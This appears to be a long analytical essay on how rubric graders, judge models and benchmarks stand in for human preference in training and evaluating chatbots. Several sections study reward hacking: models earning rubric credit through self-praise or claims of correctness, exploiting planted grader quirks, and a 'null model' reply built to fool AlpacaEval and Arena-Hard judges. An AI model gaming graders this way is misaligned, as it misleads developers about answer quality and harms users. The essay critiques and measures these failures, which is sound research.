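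The gains in finished chatbots are harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues used their reward model to train a chatbot, and its average win rate on three tests rose from 52.9 to 69.7 percent. GPT-4 judged all three tests, and its ratings had also helped to train the reward model, so part of the rise may reflect what GPT-4 tends to rate highly. The students, who judged independently of GPT-4, favoured the trained chatbot in 64.3 percent of comparisons on average. But they compared it with older OpenAI models, not with the same chatbot before training, so that figure can't show how much the training improved it in human judgment.

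Tests of mathematics or coding don't depend on a judge's taste, but they measure ability, which is only part of what people want from a chatbot. *Olmo 3* reports an example from the development of a version for everyday chat. Both the GPT judge and the size rule tended to put longer answers first, and models trained on such pairs became wordy. The developers therefore removed chat pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The resulting model gave shorter answers and scored lower on some benchmarks, particularly in mathematics. In the developers' informal tests, however, the shorter answers won almost every time, and they chose that version.

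## How much human judgement is in a rubric grader?

UltraFeedback's judge applied the same four criteria to every prompt. A rubric grader works from a checklist written for the particular prompt. Each item has a weight, which is negative if the item describes something a good answer avoids. A judge model marks every item as met or not met, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for the total:

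score = (sum of the weights of all items met) / (sum of the positive weights),

with anything below 0 counted as 0. In training, this score is the reward.

Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever, and an invented rubric has four items.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months needs urgent care | 8 | Met | Not met |
| Asks how old the baby is | 5 | Not met | Met |
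| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | Met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin, which can harm children | −6 | Met | Not met |
| Points earned | | 4 | 7 |
| Score (out of 15 points) | | 0.27 | 0.47 |

Answer B wins, but that result depends on how the formula treats the negative item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives credit for each bad thing an answer avoids. A then scores 10/21 (0.48) and B scores 13/21 (0.62), but a blank page scores 0.29 because it doesn't recommend aspirin. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses no negative items in training. Without the negative item, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.47, so A wins even though it recommends aspirin.

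A person or a program has to choose the rubric's items, decide how much each is worth, and judge whether an answer meets them. Experts can write and weight the items with great care without ever being asked whether anyone would prefer the answers with higher totals.

### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, contains an unusual amount of expert judgement. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it has 5,000 health conversations. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, about 48,000 criteria in all, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points.

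A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check it, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions for a smaller set of criteria that several physicians had agreed on. OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, which is the average of a grader's score on the criteria that people marked as met and its score on those they marked as unmet. A grader can't do well by marking everything as met. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mahmoud and colleagues report 0.79 to 0.81 for three newer models, on medical and science questions.

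Physicians also disagree with one another. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, groups of 90 and 45 physicians made 82,500 decisions about the same answers and criteria. Their agreement depended heavily on which model had written the answers. It fell below 0.6 in about 6 percent of cases for the three models with the best agreement, but in about 28 percent for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A grader's scores can also change when it grades the same answers again. When GPT-6 Astra graded the same 100 answers four times for *RAR^2* (2026), the total changed for 24 of them.

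A HealthBench score is therefore evidence of how well an answer meets physicians' standards, as a model applies them. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* describes the benchmark's aim as "alignment with clinical realities", a fair summary that doesn't imply anything about which answers patients would choose.

### Criteria written by models

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Given the question and a reference answer, the model wrote a list of criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers assigned these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. GPT-4o-mini then graded the answers. In the version that worked best, it used the whole list to give a single rating from 1 to 10, so the judge model also determined how to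 balance the criteria.

One experiment directly compares physicians' rubrics with model-written ones. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
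| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9 |

The model-written rubrics were about as useful as the physicians', provided that the model had seen a reference answer. Clinicians had vetted HealthBench's reference answers, so human judgement entered through them. In the larger training sets, some of the reference answers may come from language models. As with UltraFeedback, the training judge, here GPT-4o-mini, also scored the main tests, which may have inflated the gains.

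*RubricHub* automates more of the process, for about 110,000 prompts. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each write a rubric after being shown an example answer, and a model merges the rubrics. The system then takes two high-scoring answers and adds harder criteria based on whatever seems to make an excellent answer exceptional. Those answers are selected partly by their scores on the merged rubric, so the added criteria could reinforce any quirk in it. The final medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria.

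Li and colleagues used these rubrics to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 67.2 for the much larger GPT-5. Since physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, this is good evidence that models can anticipate much of what physicians list, but weaker evidence that the answers are better than GPT-5's. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't reward thorough coverage, a separate version trained with science rubrics scored 58.5, compared with 85.7 for GPT-5.

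Negative criteria were dropped from the rubrics because training worked better without them (66.2 against 63.2 on HealthBench). This is apparently because graders often misjudge such criteria. Dropping them is a sensible response to an unreliable grader, but it leaves the rubrics without any penalties. Training separately penalized very long answers.

### What the papers claim about human preference

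Gunjal and colleagues write that rubrics help smaller judge models "align effectively with human preferences". Their test began with 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved. OpenAI's o3 made a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning, and people checked that it was worse. A judge model counted as agreeing with human preferences if it scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate.

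This shows that a checklist helps a judge notice deliberate damage. In training, a grader mostly has to choose between two genuine attempts, which is harder. The best results also came from rubrics that a model wrote after being shown a reference answer. If the reference was the approved answer itself, as seems likely, the rubric described the answer that was supposed to win. Rubrics written without a reference helped less, though judges still did better with them than with no rubric.

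In *RubricHub*, Li and colleagues make a weaker claim, calling rubrics "a structured proxy for verification". They had people check whether graders apply individual criteria correctly. On 940 criteria, a 30-billion-parameter grader reached an F1 of 0.90 against people's verdicts. This agreement is impressive, but it can't show whether people would prefer the answers that meet more of the criteria.

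*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), on image generation, is confusing because its stated aim is to find the rubric closest to "the underlying human preference distribution", but its ideal preference model is "instantiated by a highly capable LLM judge". This definition replaces people's judgement with a language model's, though people's choices may still enter through the existing preference pairs from which the method extracts its rubrics.

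*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) compares its judge model's combined scores with people's overall judgements. The judge rates reports on data by several listed qualities and averages the ratings. Four people with data science experience compared five reports at a time, and the researchers picked the version of the judge that best matched their rankings. On one dataset, that version's rank correlation with people was 0.55, so about 78 percent of pairs were in the same order. This was a suitable test, though a small one. The judge in it ran on GPT-4o, while the main experiments used the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, so the agreement may not carry over.

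### What a checklist can miss

The most direct evidence on model-written criteria comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human preference label, and had experts write rubrics from the prompts alone. Judge models then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the experts' rubric. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge matched the human label.

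| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

In one pair of answers, the user had asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric checked whether the answer pointed out the missing rate and requested it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that made up a rate of 3 percent scored higher than one that requested the real figure. Writing more rubrics didn't help, as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 percent with four rubrics to 46.8 percent with 32.

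These pairs are deliberately hard. Many were chosen because the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so some judges do worse than chance. On three general tests of reward models, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports the opposite effect: a judge scored 87.0 without a rubric and 78.5 with one it had written itself. A model's own rubric seems to help when first impressions mislead but hurt otherwise. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a newer rubric generator, still finds agreement with people on RubricBench "fairly low for all methods".

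Experts' rubrics have limits too. Even when given one, the judges in *RubricBench* got at least 14 percent of the pairs wrong. One judge noted that an answer failed a requirement in the rubric but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Some qualities are hard to write down in advance. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared lawyers' rubric scores with their choices between two pieces of legal work. It suggests that lawyers can recognize persuasive force or strategic judgement without being able to list what produces it. Choosing between two documents took them about 40 percent as long as scoring with the rubric.

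People's choices can help shape the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics that give the higher score to the report people chose from a pair, so the "human preferences" in its title are literal. On new pairs, its rubrics favored the report people chose about 65 percent of the time, a modest gain over the 61 percent for a rubric writer trained on a judge model's ratings.

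### Learning to satisfy the grader

A model trained with a rubric can hack its reward by getting the grader to mark a criterion as met when it isn't. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found answers that earned high rubric scores partly by asserting that they were correct. It is usually hard to tell how much of a rising score comes from such tricks, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known weakness in the reward. They added 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had a particular quirk, such as self-praise or certain words, and tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the quirk, and the reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the untrained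 model scored 42.8. Training with the ordinary rubric raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The model exploited quirks sooner when they often accompanied good answers. In one set of experiments, it was exploiting favoured words by step 116 and self-praise only by step 478. This is awkward for developers, because a bias towards something common in good answers may look harmless yet be the easiest to learn. The bonus for these quirks was artificial, though, so the experiments can't show how often real graders have biases this strong.

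Mahmoud and colleagues studied ordinary graders using *RubricHub* rubrics. As training went on, they showed three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) the answer for each criterion that the grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With gpt-oss-120B, the grader that Li and colleagues chose, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent.

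About a third of the grader's mistakes involved answers that covered only some parts of a criterion. In another third, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. A better grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but far fewer of them.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Better grading doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare answers from before and after training with the better grader. The models preferred the trained version on 85.8 percent of prompts when they were given the medical rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4 percent when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

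In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2 percent of the weight was for including something and only 8.6 percent was for being correct or leaving something out, so a model can collect most of the points by adding material. The likely reason for this imbalance is that a rubric writer can list what an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could go wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a larger reversal, also with *RubricHub* rubrics. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that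 the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

The researchers blame the way the points are added up. When every criterion is worth a fixed number of points, a reminder to drink water can make up for a missed emergency. They edited answers from the untrained model to see which changes raised the reward. Naming one more relevant item, without any analysis, raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer that lost its main point but gained a medical term could therefore score higher than the original.

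Making the answers 42 percent shorter didn't solve the problem. Grouping the same criteria and giving points only if an answer met all of those in a group recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, which also cancels a group's points for specified failures such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

These two studies make a strong case that rubric scores can rise while quality falls, but neither had people judge the answers. Physicians wrote the separate criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them. Without the rubric, two model judges disagreed sharply on science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2 percent of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90.3 percent. Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the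 trained one in dialogue and creative writing, so the problem doesn't affect every subject.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends the use of a second model as a check by arguing that a judge with a fixed bias would shift every score by the same amount, so it couldn't make one score fall while the other rose. This is true of a fixed bias, but if a judge gives long answers lower scores and training makes answers longer, the bias grows during training and can produce this pattern.

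Studies that asked people are more encouraging, though most address a different question. In *RAR^2*, experts compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred its model to one trained with the *Rubrics as Rewards* method in 72 of 100 medical pairs and 79 of 100 pairs on professional questions. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), three evaluators per pair compared research reports from two rubric-trained models. The new model had 12 wins, 10 ties and 8 losses, a difference that could easily be chance. These results show that some rubric methods are better than others, but neither comparison included the untrained model.

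*RubricRL* (2025), a paper on image generation, had users pick the best image from models trained with different rewards. They picked the rubric-trained model's images most often. The rubric grader also matched people's verdicts on individual criteria 94.8 percent of the time. These results may not extend to medicine, because it is easier to check whether a picture contains two red chairs than whether medical advice is sound.

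### Criteria that people can dispute

If an annotator prefers a long answer, nobody can tell from the label whether they chose it for its length, its tone or a particular fact. A rubric lists the criteria behind a score and their weights, so an expert can object to any of them without seeing the answers.

Written standards can also make graders more consistent, though graders can agree perfectly while applying a bad rubric. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models graded how serious the errors in clinical notes were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two graders from the same model family scored 0.18 without a written rubric, and two from different families scored 0.66 with one. For *iRULER* (2026), two writing tutors scored essays, and a model's scores were closer to theirs when it used a rubric (0.88 with the rubric, 0.76 without). But *Quantifying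 the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting an overall standard into separate criteria doesn't consistently bring models closer to people.

People can tell that a rubric is bad by reading it. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports confirmed errors in rubrics that financial experts had written. Three analysts who reviewed rubrics without knowing their source each preferred the machine-generated ones overall. A model-written rubric can therefore be better than a human-written one.

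The example pitfalls printed in *Rubrics as Rewards* are worded inconsistently. One for a medical question reads "Does not mention the risks", which describes a fault, while one for a chemistry question says the answer "must not" make a certain mistake, which is a requirement that a good answer meets. Both have a weight of −1, which, taken literally, penalizes the chemistry answer for avoiding the mistake. The paper's fixed-weight formula instead gives pitfalls a weight of +0.9, which fixes the chemistry example but rewards the medical answer for leaving out the risks. A judge model may well interpret each line as intended. Still, removing the pitfalls made no difference to the HealthBench score in one of the paper's tests (37.2 either way), and the inconsistency may be part of the reason.

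Being able to read the criteria helps less when there are too many to read. Medical prompts make up 27 percent of *RubricHub*, and with more than 30 criteria each, they have roughly 900,000 criteria in total. No team of physicians will check them all, but a few physicians could read several hundred and would probably notice a fault as widespread as the shortage of penalties.

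## When does a benchmark score show agreement with people?

Claims about human preference often enter a paper when it reports how a model was tested. For example, *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) trains its reward model on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's ratings determine the winners. It then uses the AlpacaEval benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, to test whether chatbots trained with that reward model are better aligned. Language models therefore picked the winners in both the reward model's training data and the final test.

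Benchmark developers have compared the rankings produced by judge models with people's votes, so there is some basis for inferring human preference from a judge model's verdicts. But that comparison supports some claims much better than others.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Researchers at Stanford released AlpacaEval in 2023. It has 805 prompts, and a judge model compares each of a system's answers with an answer from a reference model. The system's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The original instructions told the judge, GPT-4, to rank the answers as most humans would. Each verdict was therefore a prediction about people, but the leaderboard counted it as a win or a loss.

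To check such predictions, developers turned to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site began in 2023 as a project of the research group LMSYS and moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported a total of more than 82 million votes.

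AlpacaEval's judge favoured long answers, so developers could raise their models' scores by making them wordier. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues estimated how much length affected the verdicts, and calculated what each system's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the reference model's. This correction raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. That year, Tianle Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 500 difficult prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. They reported that its rankings had a 98.6 percent correlation with rankings from human votes.

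A few months later, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues tested a "null model", which gives the same reply to every prompt. The reply was unrelated to the user's question, so nobody who had asked the question would prefer it. But it imitated the layout of the judge's instructions to confuse the judge, and it won 86.5 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, even with the length correction, and 83 percent on Arena-Hard.

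The high correlations were accurate for ordinary chatbots, whose developers had not designed the answers to exploit the judge. They aren't evidence that the judge's scores match human preferences for a system that someone has optimized against the judge. Training on a judge model's scores is a milder form of this optimization.

AlpacaEval is now mostly of historical interest, but Arena-Hard is still used in a second version. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in October 2026 on that version and on WildBench and MultiChallenge, which also rely on judge models. They did not use AlpacaEval, and they held their own vote.

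### The right ranking from unreliable verdicts

A judge can rank systems correctly even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose five systems each answer 1,000 prompts, and both people and a judge compare every answer with one from a reference model. The judge agrees with people 65 percent of the time, and its mistakes are random. People prefer 700 of system A's answers to the reference. The judge gets 455 of those 700 right and wrongly gives A 105 of the 300 that A lost, for a total of 560 wins.

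| System | Wins, according to people | Wins the judge gets right | Losses the judge counts as wins | Wins, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 455 | 105 | 560 |
| B | 600 | 390 | 140 | 530 |
| C | 500 | 325 | 175 | 500 |
| D | 400 | 260 | 210 | 470 |
| E | 300 | 195 | 245 | 440 |

The judge got 350 of every 1,000 verdicts wrong, but it still put the systems in exactly the right order, and its win totals have a correlation of 1 with people's. This is because the mistakes pull every system's total towards 500 wins in the same proportion. In real results with 1,000 prompts, chance would make any two systems next to each other in the ranking swap places about 8 percent of the time.

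Now suppose that D writes long answers and the judge favours them. The judge is still right on 65 percent of D's comparisons, but all 350 of its mistakes turn D's losses into wins. D then has 750 wins and moves from fourth place to first. The agreement rate hasn't changed, so it can't show on its own whether a ranking is correct.

Metrics do make consistent mistakes of this kind. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested automatic metrics for image generators on pairs of images in which the more familiar-looking one doesn't match the description. One description calls for an animal beside a pond and, behind it, a single small branch. The correct image shows a cockroach, while the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. Widely used metrics often scored the familiar image at least as high as the correct one, but people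 were more likely to pick the correct one. The metrics tested include PickScore and a version of HPS, both trained on people's choices. A generator could therefore score well on such a metric with familiar-looking images that get details of the description wrong.

AlpacaEval's developers reported both a correlation and the rate of agreement on individual comparisons. Their original GPT-4 judge matched the majority of human annotators on 69 percent of comparisons, while a single annotator matched the majority of the others on 66 percent. The judge's rate is respectable given how much people disagree, but it shows much weaker agreement than a correlation of 0.98 suggests.

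The right measure of agreement depends on how the score will be used. Someone choosing between two chatbots needs the systems ranked correctly, but someone labelling preference pairs needs the right winner for each prompt, or at least mistakes that are random. A correlation across systems is not evidence of either of these last two. Random mistakes also make progress harder to see. With the judge in the table, a real gain of 2 points in the win rate based on people's choices would appear as 0.6 points.

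### What a small human study can show

Many papers now check their judge model against people, but some of these checks provide less evidence than their summaries suggest. In *DeepTutor*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their AI tutor with a plain chatbot acting as a tutor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated both on ten qualities, such as personalization and faithfulness to the course material. For 45 sessions with a simulated student, two human annotators per session compared the tutors on the same qualities. People and the judge both favoured DeepTutor on all ten, and the correlation between their win rates was 0.82.

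These ten results are closer to one successful test than to ten, because the annotators compared the same two tutors in the same sessions each time. A tutor that is clearly better will probably win on most qualities with any competent judge. The correlation has only ten data points, one for each quality. Even if these were independent, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96. Comparing each of the 450 verdicts people gave across the 45 sessions with the judge's verdict would have been a more direct test.

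The study also leaves out the harder comparisons between tutors with similar scores. The judge gave four simpler tutors average scores between 3.52 and 3.57 out of 5, but only one of them was in the human test. The results therefore support the claim that DeepTutor beats a plain chatbot on these qualities, but they can't show that the judge would rank similar tutors as people do.

*RWGBench* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) publishes counts that show how agreement differs between easy and hard cases. The benchmark covers the "related work" sections of scientific papers, and one of its measures is GPT-5.5's rating of the writing. Six graduate students compared pairs of sections. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority in all five cases where at least three quarters of the votes went one way, and in 11 of all 17 cases with a clear majority. It therefore agreed in only 6 of the 12 closer cases, the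 rate expected by chance.

With so few cases, either figure could be misleading. About one time in six, random guessing would match people's choices in at least 11 of 17 cases. But a reader who saw only "100 percent agreement on high-consensus cases" would get the wrong impression. Xie and colleagues deserve credit for reporting both results.

Xie and colleagues also compared GPT-5.5's ratings with those of two other judge models. Excluding ties, GPT-5.5 ordered sections the same way as Claude Opus 95.3 percent of the time and as Gemini Pro 93.4 percent. These figures are much higher than its agreement with people, although the comparisons used different sections. Judge models can favor the same kinds of writing, so agreement among them is weak evidence of agreement with people. On average, GPT-5.5 gave the original authors' sections 0.525 out of 1 and gave sections it had written itself,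 without any papers to cite, 0.720. Xie and colleagues sensibly treat the rating as a secondary measure of style and base their conclusions about GPT-5.5 on other measures.

### Ties and discarded pairs

An agreement rate also depends on how researchers count ties. In *CoVEBench*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare 60 pairs of edited videos on eight automatic measures, including smoothness of motion and visual appeal. Agreement ranged from 85.0 to 93.3 percent. Annotators could call a tie, but automatic scores are almost never exactly equal, so the researchers treated the closest scores as ties. If people called a tie in 30 percent of cases, for example, the researchers counted the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps as ties for the metric.

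This is a reasonable rule, but it makes the percentages hard to interpret. Let t be the share of ties. A metric that had nothing to do with people's judgements would still agree with them at a rate of

t² + (1 − t) / 2.

The first term covers ties that coincide by chance, and the second covers clear choices the metric gets right by luck. This useless metric would score 44 percent with 20 percent ties and 74 percent with 80 percent ties. An agreement of 85 percent is therefore impressive when 20 percent of the comparisons are ties, but much less so when 80 percent are. Reporting agreement separately for ties and clear choices would remove the doubt.

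Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, count ties in the opposite way. They test judge models that score one conversation at a time, and they count a judge as wrong if it gives both conversations in a pair the same score. They argue that a judge that can't separate the two provides no useful signal. The last column of this table shows the results with ties left out.

| Judge model | Ties | Accuracy, counting ties as errors | Accuracy, leaving out ties |
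|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 70.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.4% | 68.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.9% | 36.8% | 85.4% |

Gemma trails Claude by 17 points under one rule and leads by 5 under the other. The last column overstates how well models with many ties do, since the pairs they could separate were probably the easier ones. Even so, most of Qwen's apparent failure comes from using too few different scores, which the first accuracy figure alone doesn't show.

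The correct answers in *PADMÉ* are synthetic. Chang and colleagues instructed an AI agent to behave well, acceptably or badly on a quality such as friendliness. In each pair of conversations, they labelled the one in which the agent had the better instructions as the winner. Three people judged each of 150 pairs, and their majority agreed with the label 73.3 percent of the time. The researchers then discarded every pair in which either of two judge models disagreed with the label. On the remaining 104 pairs, people agreed with the label 84.6 percent of the time.

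The filter removed bad labels. People agreed with the label in 38.9 percent of the 36 pairs that the first judge rejected. But the two percentages describe different sets of pairs. People had agreed with the label in 22 of the 46 pairs that the filter discarded. The test no longer includes pairs where people were right and one of the filtering models was wrong, which are the pairs that would reveal a weakness shared by judge models. The annotators were hardly more confident about the remaining pairs than about the full set, so the filter doesn't seem to have kept only the obvious cases.

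The remaining errors also limit what a high score means. If people reject about 15 percent of the labels, a judge that always agreed with people would score about 85 percent, almost exactly Claude Opus 5's result. A judge that scored 95 percent would have to agree with some labels that people reject.

### What a benchmark average measures

Many papers avoid judge models and report an average over several tests. Counting every test equally is a choice here too, as it was in UltraFeedback, even though it looks neutral. Suppose model A scores 80 on knowledge, 40 on code and 60 on following instructions, while model B scores 60, 50 and 75. B has the higher average, 61.7 against 60. If the developers add a second knowledge test with the same results as the first, knowledge makes up half of the average, and A leads by 65 to 61.3 although neither model has changed.

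Real collections of tests are uneven in this way. Of the 16 ability tests in *RSI Arena*, six concern knowledge and reasoning and two concern code, so a plain average would give these subjects 37.5 and 12.5 percent of the weight. The questions people typed in during the study's vote had a different mix, with 18 percent asking for analysis, 15 percent for explanations, 12 percent each for advice and mathematics, and 8 percent for coding. Huang and colleagues use the median of 12 of the tests, which prevents one extreme result from dominating, but the score still depends on which tests are chosen.

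Weighting the tests to match what people ask wouldn't make the average measure preference, because the tests record whether answers are correct and in the required form. One model in *RSI Arena* scored 2.3 percent on a science test, largely because 1,504 of its 1,584 answers left out the required "Answer: X" line, which a person reading them might not have noticed.

An average score can also rise while something people value gets worse. During the development of *Olmo 3*, the average rose while the ability to follow precise instructions declined. Like VideoDPO's higher VBench total, the higher average is evidence of improvement on the chosen tests, but it doesn't establish whether users would accept the tradeoff.

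The same applies to averages of a judge's ratings. DeepTutor's headline improvement of 10.8 percent is an average over ten qualities, all weighted equally. About a quarter of the improvement comes from "vividness", which rewards formats such as tables, lists and code, and less than 4 percent comes from faithfulness to the course material. A student revising for an exam might reasonably want different weights.

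### When votes and benchmarks disagree

*RSI Arena* is a good recent test of how far benchmarks and people agree, because it used both to evaluate the same models. Ten AI agents each had six days to turn the same base model into a chatbot. Huang and colleagues then ran the benchmarks and invited people, at a conference and online, to compare answers without knowing which model had written them. The table scales benchmark results so that the base model scores 0 and NVIDIA Instruct, the chatbot that the base model's developer had made from it, scores 100. The human ratings come from 795 votes and are adjusted for length and formatting.

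| Agent that trained the model | Benchmark result | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76 | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47 | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52 | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57 | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41 | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45 | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32 | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41 | 887 |

Benchmarks and people agreed on the best model but not on much of the order below it. The model that MiniMax trained came second on the benchmarks and fifth with people. The rank correlation between benchmarks and people was 0.73 before the adjustment for style. Among single benchmarks, WildBench had the highest correlation with people's rankings, at 0.95, followed by Arena-Hard at 0.85. The AIME 2026 mathematics competition had a correlation of only 0.10. Muse's model had by far the best AIME score, 66.7 against 21.7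 for NVIDIA Instruct, yet people ranked it eighth. It had learned to reason at length before answering, and in 8.6 percent of its answers the reasoning used up all the space allowed, so the system forced a reply.

WildBench's result is encouraging for judge models, but part of it may come from people and judge models both tending to pick longer answers. The longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that had a winner. A model's typical answer length correlated at 0.78 with its rating, so length alone would have predicted people's ranking slightly better than the 12 benchmarks did.

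The style adjustment adds differences in length, headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley–Terry formula. It estimates how much each one attracts votes, then rates the models as if their answers had looked alike. Arena has shown these adjusted ratings by default since May 2025. They are useful for checking whether a model is winning because of how its answers look, but they no longer describe what people chose. In a later round, the adjusted ratings of Astra's model and NVIDIA Instruct were nearly equal, at 1,061 and 1,054. When people compared the two directly, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 times and Astra's model 18. Some of those voters may have preferred the longer answers because they were more complete, and the adjustment can't separate that from a preference for length itself.

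For that later round, each agent had received the votes on its own model and three more days of training. Eight of the ten models did better in people's votes relative to NVIDIA Instruct, and the median change across all ten was a gain of 28 points. The median benchmark gain was only 2 points, and the changes in the two measures had a correlation of −0.19. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Still, papers on preference training usually report a change after training, and here a benchmark that ranked finished models fairly well did little to predict which ones people would find improved.

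MiniMax's model rose by 68 points in people's ratings relative to NVIDIA Instruct, but its benchmark result fell by 18, mostly because many answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs read. On a safety test, its score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Neither the votes nor the ability benchmarks had measured this behavior.

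## What is lost when nobody is asked?

People's judgments contain information that a formula can't supply, such as how much people disagree. They can also miss problems, and the votes in *RSI Arena* missed a rise in harmful answers.

### One ranking for people who differ

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about issues that divide the participant's community. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The participants had no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

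No model was most people's favourite. Kirk and colleagues looked for the model that a US sample, roughly matched to the census, would choose most often. Shown beside answers from three other models picked at random, that model's answer would get the highest rating 45 percent of the time. That is well above the 25 percent expected by chance, but participants would still prefer another model more than half the time. A narrow second place counts the same as last, so the figure doesn't show that most participants disliked the favourite. It also mixes lasting differences in taste with differences in topic and random variation in where people put the slider.

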